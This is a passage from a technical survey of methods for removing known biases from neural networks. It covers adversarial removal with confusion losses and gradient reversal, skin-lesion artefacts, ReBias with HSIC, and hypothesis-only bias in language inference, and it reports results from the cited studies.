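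Roy and Boddeti simulated a model with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task head. When they held the task head at zero, reversal circled the solution, while entropy maximisation converged. They also repeated Xie and colleagues' face experiment. A classifier trained afterwards recovered the lighting with 40% accuracy, compared with 57% for the earlier method, and accuracy on identity was the same. They took the 57% from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. When they trained both versions themselves on a toy problem, the gap was smaller, at 63% against 70%.

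### One head for each unwanted variable

In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) used the confusion loss from Tzeng and colleagues to remove named biases from face classifiers. They preferred it to reversal because reversal "penalizes correct classifications", while the confusion loss's uniform target makes the adversary equally uninformative about every class.

Their network has one head for the task and one adversary head for each unwanted variable. Each head can learn from its own dataset, so no single image needs all the labels, which helps because most datasets are labelled for only one purpose. The age and gender labels came from 60,000 photographs of actors on the film site IMDb, and the head pose labels came from a second dataset. For ancestral origin, the team gathered 14,000 faces by web search and sorted them by hand into four broad regions.

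Training alternates between two steps, as in Edwards and Storkey's version. The adversary heads first learn to predict their variables as well as they can. The encoder and task head then learn to reduce L_task + α L_conf, where L_conf is the average confusion loss over all the adversary heads and α = 0.1.

Alvi and colleagues also weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. An adversary with no information then does best by assigning every class equal probability, which matches the encoder's target.

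One experiment trained gender classifiers on faces in which gender and age were completely linked. One training set had only women up to 30 and men over 40, and the other reversed the ages. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women at each age, an ordinary network trained on the first set scored 70%, and removing age information from its representation raised this to 86%. For the second set, accuracy rose from 62% to 82%. The ordinary networks had often classified people by age, for example labelling young men as women.

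The effect was smaller in an age classifier trained on the actors as they came, where the women tend to be younger than the men. The ordinary network guessed too low for women and too high for men. Removing gender brought the two distributions of predicted ages closer together, with a divergence of 0.027 instead of 0.049. Accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%, although the test set was balanced by gender. (A prediction one age band out still counted as correct.)

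A third experiment removed three variables at once. For each task, Alvi and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict each unwanted variable from the representation. These are five of the twelve combinations:

| Task | Task accuracy before and after | Variable removed | Accuracy on it before | After | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.79, 0.74 | Gender | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
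| Age | 0.79, 0.74 | Ancestral origin | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ancestral origin | 0.94, 0.95 | Gender | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gender | 0.99, 0.99 | Age | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Pose | 0.84, 0.84 | Ancestral origin | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

In nine of the twelve combinations, accuracy on the unwanted variable fell to within five percentage points of chance. The worst result was ancestral origin in the pose network, at 0.39. Before removal, a network trained only to estimate which way a head is turned, starting from a network pretrained on faces, held enough information to identify gender 99% of the time. Only the age classifier lost task accuracy, and it lost more here than when gender was the only variable removed.

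### Mutual information as the objective

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from the quantity they want to reduce, the mutual information between the representation Z and the bias variable B. The encoder and task head should minimise

L_task + λ I(Z;B)

Xie and colleagues' objective amounts to the same thing when the head and the adversary are perfect, and here too the encoder can lower I(Z;B) only by raising H(B|Z). Computing H(B|Z) requires the true probability of each bias class given Z, which is unknown, so an auxiliary network called the bias predictor estimates it as Q. Training the predictor on the bias labels with ordinary cross-entropy brings Q closer to the true probabilities.

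The encoder then has two adversarial terms, and the full objective for encoder and head is

L_task + λ E[Σ Q(b|Z) log Q(b|Z)] − μ L_adv

The middle term is the negative entropy of the predictor's output. With two classes it is −0.056 when the output is 0.99 and −0.693 when it is 0.5, so minimising it pushes the output towards an even split, much as the confusion loss does. The last term raises the predictor's error through a gradient reversal layer. The method therefore combines the two approaches, weighted by λ and μ.

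Kim and colleagues state that their method assumes somebody knows the bias exists and has labels or other metadata, such as statistics, that describe it. They contrast this with domain adaptation, where the developer has images from the target collection but no description of what is different about them.

### Colour as an eight-level label

Kim and colleagues' colour experiment shows how a program can produce the bias labels. They gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own mean colour and coloured each training image with a random variation on that colour. For the test images, they chose the mean colour at random. To make the labels, a program shrank each image by a factor of 4 and divided the colour range of 0 to 255 into eight equal levels. The bias predictor, a network of two convolutional layers, had to predict these levels from the representation.

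Each level covers 32 values, so 0 to 31 is level 0, 32 to 63 is level 1, and so on up to level 7. In a supplement, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) list the mean colours as red, green and blue values. If the program cuts each of the three channels separately, four of them become:

| Digit | Colour | Red, green, blue | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crimson | 220, 20, 60 | 6, 0, 1 |
| 1 | Teal | 0, 128, 128 | 0, 4, 4 |
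| 3 | Bondi blue | 0, 149, 182 | 0, 4, 5 |
| 9 | Maroon | 128, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |

The coding captures roughly which colour is where, which is enough to tell crimson from teal. An encoder that hides the levels has lost most of the information that made colour a shortcut to the digit. Teal and bondi blue differ by only one level in one channel. The ordinary network also had trouble with this pair, making similar mistakes on test images in either colour.

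The coding also discards a good deal:

- Shades within a level become identical. Green values of 128 and 159 get the same label, while 127 and 128, which nobody could tell apart, get different ones. The random variation is wider than a level even in the most biased training set, with a standard deviation of about 36, so digits of one class often receive neighbouring labels.
- Cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels. Predicting level 3 when the answer is 4 costs as much as predicting 0 with the same confidence.
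- Shrinking the image removes fine detail. A patch of thin stripes and a plain patch of the same average shade can get the same label, which is one reason why texture resists this kind of coding.

The labels may also contain information the encoder should keep. Even a small map of colour levels shows roughly where the ink is, and therefore some of the digit's shape, unless the program leaves out the background.

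Despite this coarseness, the method beat both an ordinary network and the confusion loss at every strength of bias tested. It did about as well as a network that was given only greyscale digits, and usually slightly better. Since the original digits are greyscale, that is close to the best result one could hope for. But converting the images to greyscale would have solved this problem without an adversary, so the experiment mainly checks that the method works on a problem with a known solution.

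### Dogs, cats and faces

Photographs of dogs and cats are a harder test because colour and animal are more difficult to separate. Kim and colleagues sorted a public collection by hand into bright and dark animals, leaving out those that fitted neither class, such as dalmatians and white cats with dark stripes. One training set had 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats. A network trained on one set and tested on the other does badly if it relies on brightness.

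| Method | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats, tested on the reverse | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats, tested on the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.750 | 0.665 |
| Greyscale images | 0.837 | 0.719 |
| Confusion loss | 0.853 | 0.781 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.836 | 0.781 |
| Confusion loss and reversal | 0.894 | 0.861 |
| Kim and colleagues' method without reversal | 0.885 | 0.863 |
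| Kim and colleagues' full method | 0.903 | 0.873 |

Converting the images to greyscale did not solve the problem this time, because a bright dog is still bright in black and white. The confusion loss did slightly better than gradient reversal in one direction and equally well in the other, so neither was clearly better here. Combining the two helped much more than switching from one to the other. The full method beat the simple combination by only about one point.

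The gains on faces were mostly smaller. The training sets followed Alvi and colleagues' design: one contained young women and older men, and the other contained older women and young men. When gender classifiers were tested on the opposite set, accuracy rose from 0.599 to 0.680 in one direction and from 0.578 to 0.642 in the other. These scores are still poor, since guessing gives 0.5. For age classifiers with gender removed, the confusion loss did better than the full method on both opposite sets (0.668 against 0.653, and 0.642 against 0.622).

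Kim and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how age and gender are related. Digits and their colours are a win-win case in Xie and colleagues' sense, but age and gender are not completely independent in faces, so removing one may damage features needed to predict the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that a specific bias must be deeply understood before it is removed. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

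This explanation does not cover another difference between Kim and colleagues' results and those of Alvi and colleagues. Alvi and colleagues reported that the confusion loss added 16 points when they trained on young women and older men. In Kim and colleagues' version of the same experiment, it added about one point on the general test set (0.844 to 0.856) and four on the opposite set. The two groups used different networks and cleaned the data differently. Alvi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on faces and froze its early layers, which may have preserved good features for gender no matter how skewed the new data were. The general test set was a sample of actors not balanced by age and gender, so it probably also shared some of the bias, which would explain why the ordinary network already scored 0.844.

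### A two-class label where both losses did harm

An independent comparison was less favourable to both losses. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) used small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the bias label had two values, colour and greyscale. The training images were 95% colour for five of the kinds and 95% greyscale for the other five. The test set showed every kind equally often in colour and greyscale.

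An ordinary network scored 88.5%. Accuracy fell to 83.8% with the confusion loss and to 84.1% with a version of reversal. Adversarial training did make colour harder to detect, as a simple classifier could tell colour from greyscale 99.0% of the time before it and 78.2% afterwards. But the representation also became worse at separating the objects.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a network on colour images alone, so that it had no bias of this kind to learn. A linear classifier could still use the network's representation to distinguish colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy. The distinction seems to arise naturally in features useful for recognising objects, so removing it from the representation can also remove some of those features.

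The contrast with the dogs and cats may come partly from the training data. Kim and colleagues' training sets had no exceptions to the link between brightness and animal, and ordinary training did badly. Wang and colleagues left in 5% exceptions, and their ordinary network already scored 88.5%, so there was less room to improve. Kim and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

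The bias labels were still useful without an adversary. Wang and colleagues trained a network with a shared encoder and two output heads, one for colour images and one for greyscale images. At test time they added the two heads' scores, and accuracy rose to 92.0%. They also tested recognition of attributes such as smiling in celebrity photographs, with gender as the bias. There, the confusion loss lowered mean average precision from 74.7% to 71.9%, whereas separate heads raised it to 76.3%. Both methods require the bias to be named and divided into classes. Wang and colleagues leave open what to do if the bias is not discrete or if researchers have not noticed it.

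### Skin markings, rulers and instruments

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin to mark a suspicious lesion, or place a ruler beside it. Earlier studies had found that both artefacts can mislead networks that classify melanoma. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested whether an adversary could reduce this effect. They labelled the rulers by hand. A program searched for the markings by ink colour, and a person checked the results.

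To make the bias strong enough to measure, they skewed a public collection of 35,574 images. They removed the benign lesions that had markings and duplicated the malignant ones that had them, and did much the same for rulers. The test set had 130 lesions, 23 of them malignant, each photographed with and without markings. For the ruler test, they superimposed rulers on the plain photographs. Because both versions show the same lesions, any difference in score comes from the artefact. Scores are given as AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

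| Method | Lesions with markings | Lesions with rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Alvi and colleagues' method | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss and reversal | 0.949 | 0.958 |

On the same lesions without artefacts, every method scored at least 0.99, so removing the bias barely reduced performance, but it did not remove the whole effect of the artefacts. The best method differed between the two biases, and only the combination of confusion loss and reversal did well on both. Most of these scores had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across six training runs, so the gap between 0.957 and 0.949 means little, while the gains on rulers are much larger than this variation.

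The third named bias was the instrument that took the image. The collection had no record of it, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used image size as a stand-in, on the advice of the organisation that runs the collection. Eight sizes covered 98% of the images, and they discarded the rest. They did not skew the data artificially for this bias. They wanted a network that works better on images from other sources, and they tried five network designs on five test sets.

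The results were mixed. With the ResNeXt-101 network, Alvi and colleagues' method raised AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on one set of ordinary clinical photographs and from 0.853 to 0.908 on a set of skin-microscope images. With the closely related ResNet-101 and the same labels, it lowered AUC on all five test sets. Kim and colleagues' method lowered AUC on four of the five with ResNeXt-101. Choosing a method for a new network or dataset therefore requires testing the candidates on data from a different source. Overall, adding a second adversary for markings or rulers worked no better than removing the instrument alone.

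Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei list having to label artefacts in every training image as a drawback, though they note that untrained people can often spot them quickly. An earlier study suggests that labelling more artefacts may not be enough. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven artefacts by hand in about 3,500 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They then applied Kim and colleagues' method with seven adversary heads at once. In their hardest test, artefacts associated with malignancy in the training images were associated with benign lesions in the test images, and vice versa. The method raised AUC only from 0.447 to 0.514, which is about chance. Replacing everything around the lesion with an average background gave an AUC of 0.624.

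The method did help on images from another source, raising AUC from 0.722 to 0.760 on skin-microscope images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on clinical photographs. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the seven heads one at a time, so a single bad head may have made the rest perform worse.

But Bissoto and colleagues also had evidence that the seven labels missed much of the bias. In the original data, none of the artefacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Yet in earlier work, networks reached an AUC of 0.711 on images with a black box over the lesion that hid at least 70% of the picture. The networks may have combined many weak correlations. Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the real sources of bias are hard to find, such as subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see but a network can easily use.

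## Biases that cannot be labelled, and the use of deliberately biased models

Every adversary described so far learned from labels for biases that people can sort into classes, such as gender, eight levels of colour or the presence of a ruler. Bahng and colleagues argue that some common biases in photographs and video cannot be sorted this way. Their method, ReBias, replaces the labels with a deliberately biased network and trains the main network to differ from it.

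### What each remedy has to know

Bahng and colleagues group earlier remedies by what a developer must already be able to do:

- **Separate the bias from the signal inside an input.** The developer can then delete the bias from every image. Converting coloured digits to greyscale is an easy case.
- **Produce new examples with a given bias.** The developer can then add frogs in deserts and birds in swamps until the animal and the background are unrelated. But unusual photographs are expensive to collect, and a program that generates them may change the wrong property or produce unrealistic images.
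- **Read the bias off each input.** This requires either a recorded label or a classifier that can supply one. An employer, for example, may have each applicant's gender on file.

Adversarial removal depends on reading the bias off each input.

All three fail for texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as fur, scales or rippled water. A network may recognise a swan by the texture of the water around it, and no known procedure cleanly separates an object's texture from its shape. Labelling texture would require either a list of every texture or a numerical scale that covers them all, and Bahng and colleagues consider neither feasible. A single photograph may also contain feathers, reeds and water, so it has no single texture to record.

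The claim that image networks favour texture has weakened since 2020. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how far accuracy depended on each. They found that convolutional networks, which process images through small filters, rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and designs reduce this reliance. Texture mattered more in networks for satellite and aerial images. The finding matters less for ReBias than it might seem, because a network restricted to small patches picks up local shape as well as texture. But local shape can be good evidence of what an image shows, as a beak is of a bird, so it is less clear that reliance on it should be removed.

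### Scenery in videos

Networks that recognise actions in video also tend to rely on static cues, such as the place, the objects in it and people's clothes, which video datasets rarely label. Bahng and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts "swimming" when someone plays football near a pool.

These cues can be very informative. To identify actions, Choi, Gao and colleagues (*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, 2019) fitted a simple classifier on top of a network trained only to recognise places. On UCF-101, a dataset of 101 actions, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for guessing.

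Choi and colleagues also showed that scenes are not entirely beyond labelling. They ran the place classifier over their training videos and used its output as the bias label for an adversary with gradient reversal. A classifier's accuracy at recovering those labels from the representation fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing would give 0.3%. They then trained the network further on HMDB-51, another action dataset. Accuracy there was 56.7%, compared with 53.6% without debiasing. (Part of the gain came from a second loss, which penalised confident answers when the people in the video were masked out.)

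With the adversary alone, accuracy was 56.2% when each video was labelled with a probability for every scene type, and 54.5% when it had a single scene label. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the many scene types that resemble one another, which supports the view that scenes do not fall into clearly separate classes.

Their labels also cover only scenes, not objects or people. *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) later tested the method on HMDB-51 videos whose backgrounds had been replaced. The method scored 40.0%, below the 43.9% for ordinary training. This test used a newer underlying network, so the result may not reflect how the method performs in its original setting.

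A bias can lack labels because developers know about it but cannot list its classes, as with texture, or because nobody has noticed it. The second reason probably applies to whatever allowed Bissoto and colleagues' networks to diagnose skin lesions that were mostly covered up. ReBias addresses only known biases. Unnoticed biases call for methods that infer the bias from how training proceeds, which the next section covers.

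### A network that can learn little except the bias

A developer who cannot list every texture can still build a network that has access to little else. The key quantity is the receptive field, the part of the input that can affect a single unit of the network. If it is small, the network can detect fur but cannot work out the outline of the whole animal. Bahng and colleagues used three such restrictions:

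| Bias | Main network, f | Restricted network, g |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour of digits | Filters of 7×7 pixels | The same layers with filters of 1×1 pixel |
| Texture in photographs | ResNet18, receptive field of 435 pixels | BagNet18, receptive field of 43 pixels |
| Static cues in video | 3D-ResNet18, receptive field of 19 frames | 2D-ResNet18, one frame |

They suggest similar restrictions for language. A network could answer questions about a picture without access to it, or judge a sentence from its words but not their order.

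Two conditions define an ideal class of restricted networks, G. Here B is the bias, S the signal and X the input.

- **Recall:** whatever the joint distribution of bias and input, some g in G can recover the bias, so that g(X) ≈ p(B|X).
- **Precision:** every g in G is independent of the signal once the bias is known, or g(X) ⊥ S | B. In the frog example, such a network could learn about the animal only what follows from the swamp.

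If recall fails, the restricted network cannot capture part of the bias, and the main network can keep relying on that part. If precision fails, the restricted network also learns legitimate cues, and training discourages the main network from using them. Bahng and colleagues do not expect any real class of networks to satisfy both conditions perfectly. They add the penalty to the ordinary task loss, so the main network can keep a cue that helps enough with the task.

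### Measuring dependence between two networks

Without bias labels, an adversary has nothing to predict. ReBias instead measures how strongly the outputs of f and g depend on each other, using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). A simple version of the calculation works like this:

1. Take a batch of m images and compute both networks' outputs for each.
2. For each network, make a table of how similar its outputs are for every pair of images. Similarity is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
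3. Subtract each row's average. A positive entry now means that the network treats two images as more alike than usual.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the results and divide by (m − 1)².

A high score means that the two networks tend to treat the same pairs of images as alike. With the similarity function that Bahng and colleagues use, the true value over all data is zero exactly when the outputs are independent. (In training they use a corrected formula that removes a bias in small batches.)

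For example, take four images: a red 0, a blue 0, a red 1 and a blue 1. Suppose g responds only to colour, giving a similarity of 1 for two images of the same colour and 0 otherwise. After subtraction, every entry in its table is +½ or −½. If f also responds only to colour, all sixteen products are +¼, so HSIC is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. If f responds only to the digit, eight products are +¼ and eight are −¼, so HSIC is 0.

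Now suppose the batch has two red 0s and two blue 1s, as it might in heavily biased data. A colour detector and a digit detector then have identical tables, and both score 0.44. On this batch, the penalty therefore discourages f from recognising digits as much as from recognising colours. The same conflict arises in adversarial removal when the bias predicts the answer.

The conflict can even make the main network use the bias in reverse. Bahng and colleagues prove that for linear networks and normally distributed inputs, independence means that the two networks' weights are at right angles, as measured with the covariance of the data. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, colour c and shape s, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If g outputs c, an f that outputs s is not independent of g, but one that outputs s − 0.9c is. Under a strong enough penalty, f would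 treat a colour as evidence against the digit it usually goes with, which is also a mistake when colour is unrelated to the digit.

Bahng and colleagues have no full theory for nonlinear networks. They argue that the penalty pushes f to separate pairs of images that g represents as similar, and to bring together pairs that g separates. They ran a small experiment on data with one bias dimension and one signal dimension, which were perfectly linked in training. An ordinary network scored 55% on unbiased data, while ReBias scored 89% using a g that received only the bias dimension. Since no training example broke the link, the improvement presumably came from variation within each class.

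### The training objective

The full objective is

min over f of { L(f) + λ · max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g L(g) ] }

L(f) and L(g) are the two networks' losses on the task, and the weights λ and λ_g are both 1 in all the experiments. Training alternates between two steps on each batch:

- Update f to lower its task loss plus its dependence on g.
- Update g to lower its own task loss while raising its dependence on f.

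The task loss makes g learn the bias. A network restricted to single pixels can predict the digit only from colour, so training it on the task teaches it which colours go with which digits, without any colour labels. The reward for dependence then leads g towards the biased solutions that rely on whatever part of the bias f still uses.

Unlike an adversary, the deliberately biased model g receives the image itself and learns from the ordinary task labels. Its limits come from its design, so it must stay small, whereas an adversary should be as capable as possible.

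### Coloured digits

Bahng and colleagues built Biased MNIST, the coloured digits from the first section, to test this method. The restricted network with 1×1 filters scored 100% when test colours matched the digits and 10%, the same as guessing, when they did not. It therefore learned the colours and nothing useful about the digits, which is close to the ideal case for ReBias.

They compared ReBias with ordinary training and three other methods. RUBi and LearnedMixin also use a deliberately biased network, but they use its answers to adjust the main network's scores during training. HEX relies on a fixed formula for texture. These are the accuracies on unbiased test data, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

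| Share of training images with the digit's own colour | Ordinary training | HEX | LearnedMixin | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 22.7 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 16.6 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 19.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 24.7 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 51.2 | 18.0 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.7 |

ReBias helped most where exceptions were rarest. With three exceptions per thousand images, its accuracy was nearly double that of ordinary training, though the ordinary result varied widely between runs (its standard error was 12.1 points). With ten exceptions per thousand, ReBias did slightly worse than ordinary training. RUBi beat ReBias by 14.4 points with five exceptions per thousand and by 5.5 points with ten.

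ReBias has the best average, but it leads RUBi by only 2.5 points, and training details can change the average by more than that. Bahng and colleagues report that replacing their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, raised the ReBias average from 61.9% to 68.0%.

LearnedMixin overcorrected for the bias. It beat ordinary training on the unbiased average, but scored only 15.2% on test digits in their usual colours. ReBias scored 100% on those images at every level of bias.

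Newer methods score higher on this benchmark. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) guesses the colour labels with a network trained for one pass over the data, and reports 90.4% accuracy at the 99.7% level. Its ordinary network scored 66.1% there, about twice the figure in Bahng and colleagues' test, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

### A texture formula applied to a colour bias

HEX did worse than ordinary training at three of the four levels, and averaged 18.0% against 51.2%. This is because of how it defines the bias. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) starts from a classic description of texture, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix. Computing it means reducing an image to 16 shades of grey and counting how often each pair of shades occurs in neighbouring pixels along a chosen direction. The 256 counts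 can distinguish fine stripes from a smooth patch, but they contain little about the overall layout.

HEX uses a version of this table with adjustable weights. During training, it makes predictions from the texture description, then subtracts from the main network's predictions whatever a linear combination of the texture-based ones can account for. Wang, He and colleagues also tried gradient reversal with an adversary that predicts the texture description from the representation. So an adversary can be trained against texture if one accepts a particular formula for texture.

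The formula captured something close to pure texture. On a mixture of four datasets of digits, a classifier using its output identified the source dataset 73.8% of the time and the digit only 16.1% of the time, compared with 25% and 10% for guessing. For an ordinary one-layer network, the figures were 68.6% and 44.7%.

A table of grey levels describes colour poorly. Two differently coloured backgrounds of similar brightness produce similar counts, so removing the information in the table leaves much of the colour bias in place. HEX lowered average accuracy on test images with the usual colours to 74.1%, which suggests that it also removed useful information about the digits.

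The comparison puts HEX at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed for colour. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) reports that HEX raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2% on PACS, a benchmark that tests networks on a style of picture absent from training, such as sketches or cartoons. The digit results show how a method can do badly when it relies on a precise definition of the wrong bias.

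### Photographs and mime artists

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues used images from ImageNet, a large public collection, sorted into nine broad classes. They had no texture labels for the test either, so they automatically grouped the images into nine clusters by low-level visual features. They averaged accuracy over every combination of cluster and class with more than ten images, so that unusual combinations, such as crabs on grass, counted as much as common ones.

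| Test | Ordinary training | BagNet18 | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test images | 90.8 | 67.7 | 91.9 |
| All combinations of texture and class | 88.8 | 65.9 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A, images that networks tend to get wrong | 24.9 | 18.8 | 29.6 |

The gain on the texture test, from 88.8% to 90.5%, is weak evidence because it is no larger than the standard error of the ReBias result. The gain on ImageNet-A is more convincing, at 4.7 points with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.6, but ImageNet-A contains many kinds of difficult image and does not isolate texture.

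BagNet18 lost only 1.8 points when the bias stopped being useful, about the same as the main network, whereas the restricted network for digits fell from 100% to chance. The clusters are probably a poor measure of texture, and small patches probably contain a good deal of real evidence about the object. Bahng and colleagues named the most common cluster for dogs, cats and monkeys "Face" and the one for birds "Eye", and a dog's face is a valid cue for a dog. The precision condition therefore seems far from satisfied here. ReBias still improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because its penalty is mild enough for the main network to keep useful cues.

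In the video test, networks were trained on ten actions from Kinetics, a large collection of online videos. The unbiased test came from Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual objects and places. A network with ordinary training scored 54.5% on Kinetics and 18.9% on Mimetics. A network limited to single frames did almost as well, at 50.7% and 18.4%, so the ordinary network made little use of motion. ReBias raised the ordinary network's scores to 55.8% and 22.4%.

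An accuracy of 22.4% is still poor when guessing among ten actions would give about 10%. The test set was also small, since Mimetics has only 713 videos for 50 actions. But the other two methods with biased networks did much worse than ordinary training on Mimetics, with RUBi scoring 13.4% and LearnedMixin 11.4%. Bahng and colleagues think adjusting the scores made a difficult task too hard to learn, whereas their penalty leaves the task loss unchanged.

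Researchers still use the approach for video. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) trains a biased and an unbiased stream together and uses HSIC to keep their features independent.

### An adversary that predicts the answer from half the input

For some tasks, a biased model is easy to build because the input has two parts. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. But in SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, hypotheses containing "nobody" or "sleeping" are mostly contradictions. A model given only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

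Nobody has a complete list of these giveaways. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, avoided the need for one by training the adversary to predict the task label instead of a bias label, using only the representation of the hypothesis. The hypothesis encoder trains against the adversary through gradient reversal, while the main classifier receives both sentences. Every training example already has a task label, so the method needs no further labels.

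In a companion paper, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, the same team derive this training scheme from a different task, predicting the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y. A model cannot do this by looking at the hypothesis alone. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P|H, y) = log p(y|P, H) + log p(P|H) − log p(y|H)

The method treats p(P|H) as constant, assuming that the premise P and hypothesis H are unrelated until the label is known. The objective is then the log-probability that the main classifier gives the correct label, minus the log-probability from a classifier that reads only the hypothesis, which the adversary estimates. The model therefore gains little when the hypothesis alone reveals the answer. Suppose the main classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. If the hypothesis-only classifier gives it 0.9, the difference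 is ln 0.95 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.05. If the hypothesis-only classifier gives it ⅓, the difference is about 1.05.

In one artificial dataset, the hypothesis follows from the premise if their first letters match, but in training every such hypothesis also has the letter "c" added. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and failed on test data that lacked it. On the same test data, the adversarial model scored 100% when the adversary was strong enough, but with weaker settings it stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

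The gains were smaller on real data. The team trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other test sets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, by less than two points in all but one case. It also lowered accuracy on SNLI itself, though only from 84.2% to 83.6% in the version that did best on SNLI's validation data. A small loss was to be expected there, because the giveaways help on SNLI. The drop on SNLI-hard, from 68.0% to 66.3%, is less encouraging, because that subset leaves out the examples that the hypothesis alone gives away. The team suggest that some bias may remain in SNLI-hard.

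They also tried pairing hypotheses with random premises and reversing the gradient for these pairs. Some gains on other datasets were much larger, including 31 points on one, but only five of the twelve improved, and SNLI accuracy fell to 78.3%.

The adversary also may not have removed the bias. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the hypothesis representation, the classifier did nearly as well as a model trained from the start to use only the hypothesis. Even with a random-weight encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy. They suggest that the information came through the word vectors, which they had not updated during training.

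The loss of accuracy can be much larger on other tasks. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied the same idea to questions about pictures. In one dataset, the answer to "What sport is…" questions is "tennis" 41% of the time, so a model can do well without using the picture. Their adversary predicts the answer from the question alone. On a test set where the common answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.7%. On held-out examples where the common answers match those in training, it fell from 65.8% to 46.9%.

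The gain came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 77.6%. Accuracy on other questions fell, from 42.7% to 27.0% for the largest group of them. Grand and Belinkov found that the network often ignored useful words in the question and settled on whatever stood out in the picture. This is a risk when the adversary predicts the task label, because anything in the question that narrows down the answer then counts as bias, including the useful clue that "What sport is…" makes "tennis" more likely than "yes".

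The same idea can target texture and scenery without a separate measure of dependence. Wang, Ge and colleagues attach an adversary to an early layer of an image network, where it predicts the object from one small patch at a time. On photographs with altered colours and textures, average accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.3%. Fioresi and colleagues repeat one frame of a video to make a motionless clip, then train the network to fail at naming the action in it. With gradient reversal alone, the network learned to give confident wrong answers to motionless clips, which is the problem that confusion losses address. Fioresi and colleagues therefore added a loss that favours equal probabilities.

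Fioresi and colleagues' full method raised accuracy on videos with substituted backgrounds from 43.9% to 53.5%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary videos by about one point. A combined score, which requires the network to be right about a video and wrong about its motionless version, rose from 27.8% to 53.2%. That score partly rewards the behaviour they trained for, so accuracy on substituted backgrounds is the fairer test. They acknowledge that their approach assumes no static information should be useful, which is rarely true of real videos, where the presence of a piano, for example, is good evidence that someone is playing it.

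### Choosing the biased model is also a specification

ReBias still requires someone to name the bias, but they do it by choosing a class of biased models. Someone must decide that texture is the problem and that a 43-pixel receptive field captures it, just as someone must decide that a hypothesis alone should never reveal the answer. Bahng and colleagues accept this requirement by assuming that the class of biased models is known.

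Specifying a bias with labels requires a list of classes and a value for every training example, whereas a restricted model requires only a judgement about where the bias can be found, such as in small patches or single frames. One restriction can also cover many biases at once. A single-frame network can pick up places, objects and clothes, while Choi and colleagues' adversary dealt only with places.

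That breadth makes mistakes harder to control. A small patch may include a dog's face along with its fur, whereas a gender label does not include an applicant's work experience. A restriction can also miss the intended bias. A network limited to 43-pixel patches might recognise the texture of grass but not the layout of a football pitch, and ReBias would then do nothing to stop the main network from relying on the layout.

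For some biases, no suitable restriction is available. An employer can easily record applicants' gender, for example, but nobody knows how to design a network that can detect gender in a CV and nothing else. Labels are still more practical in such cases.

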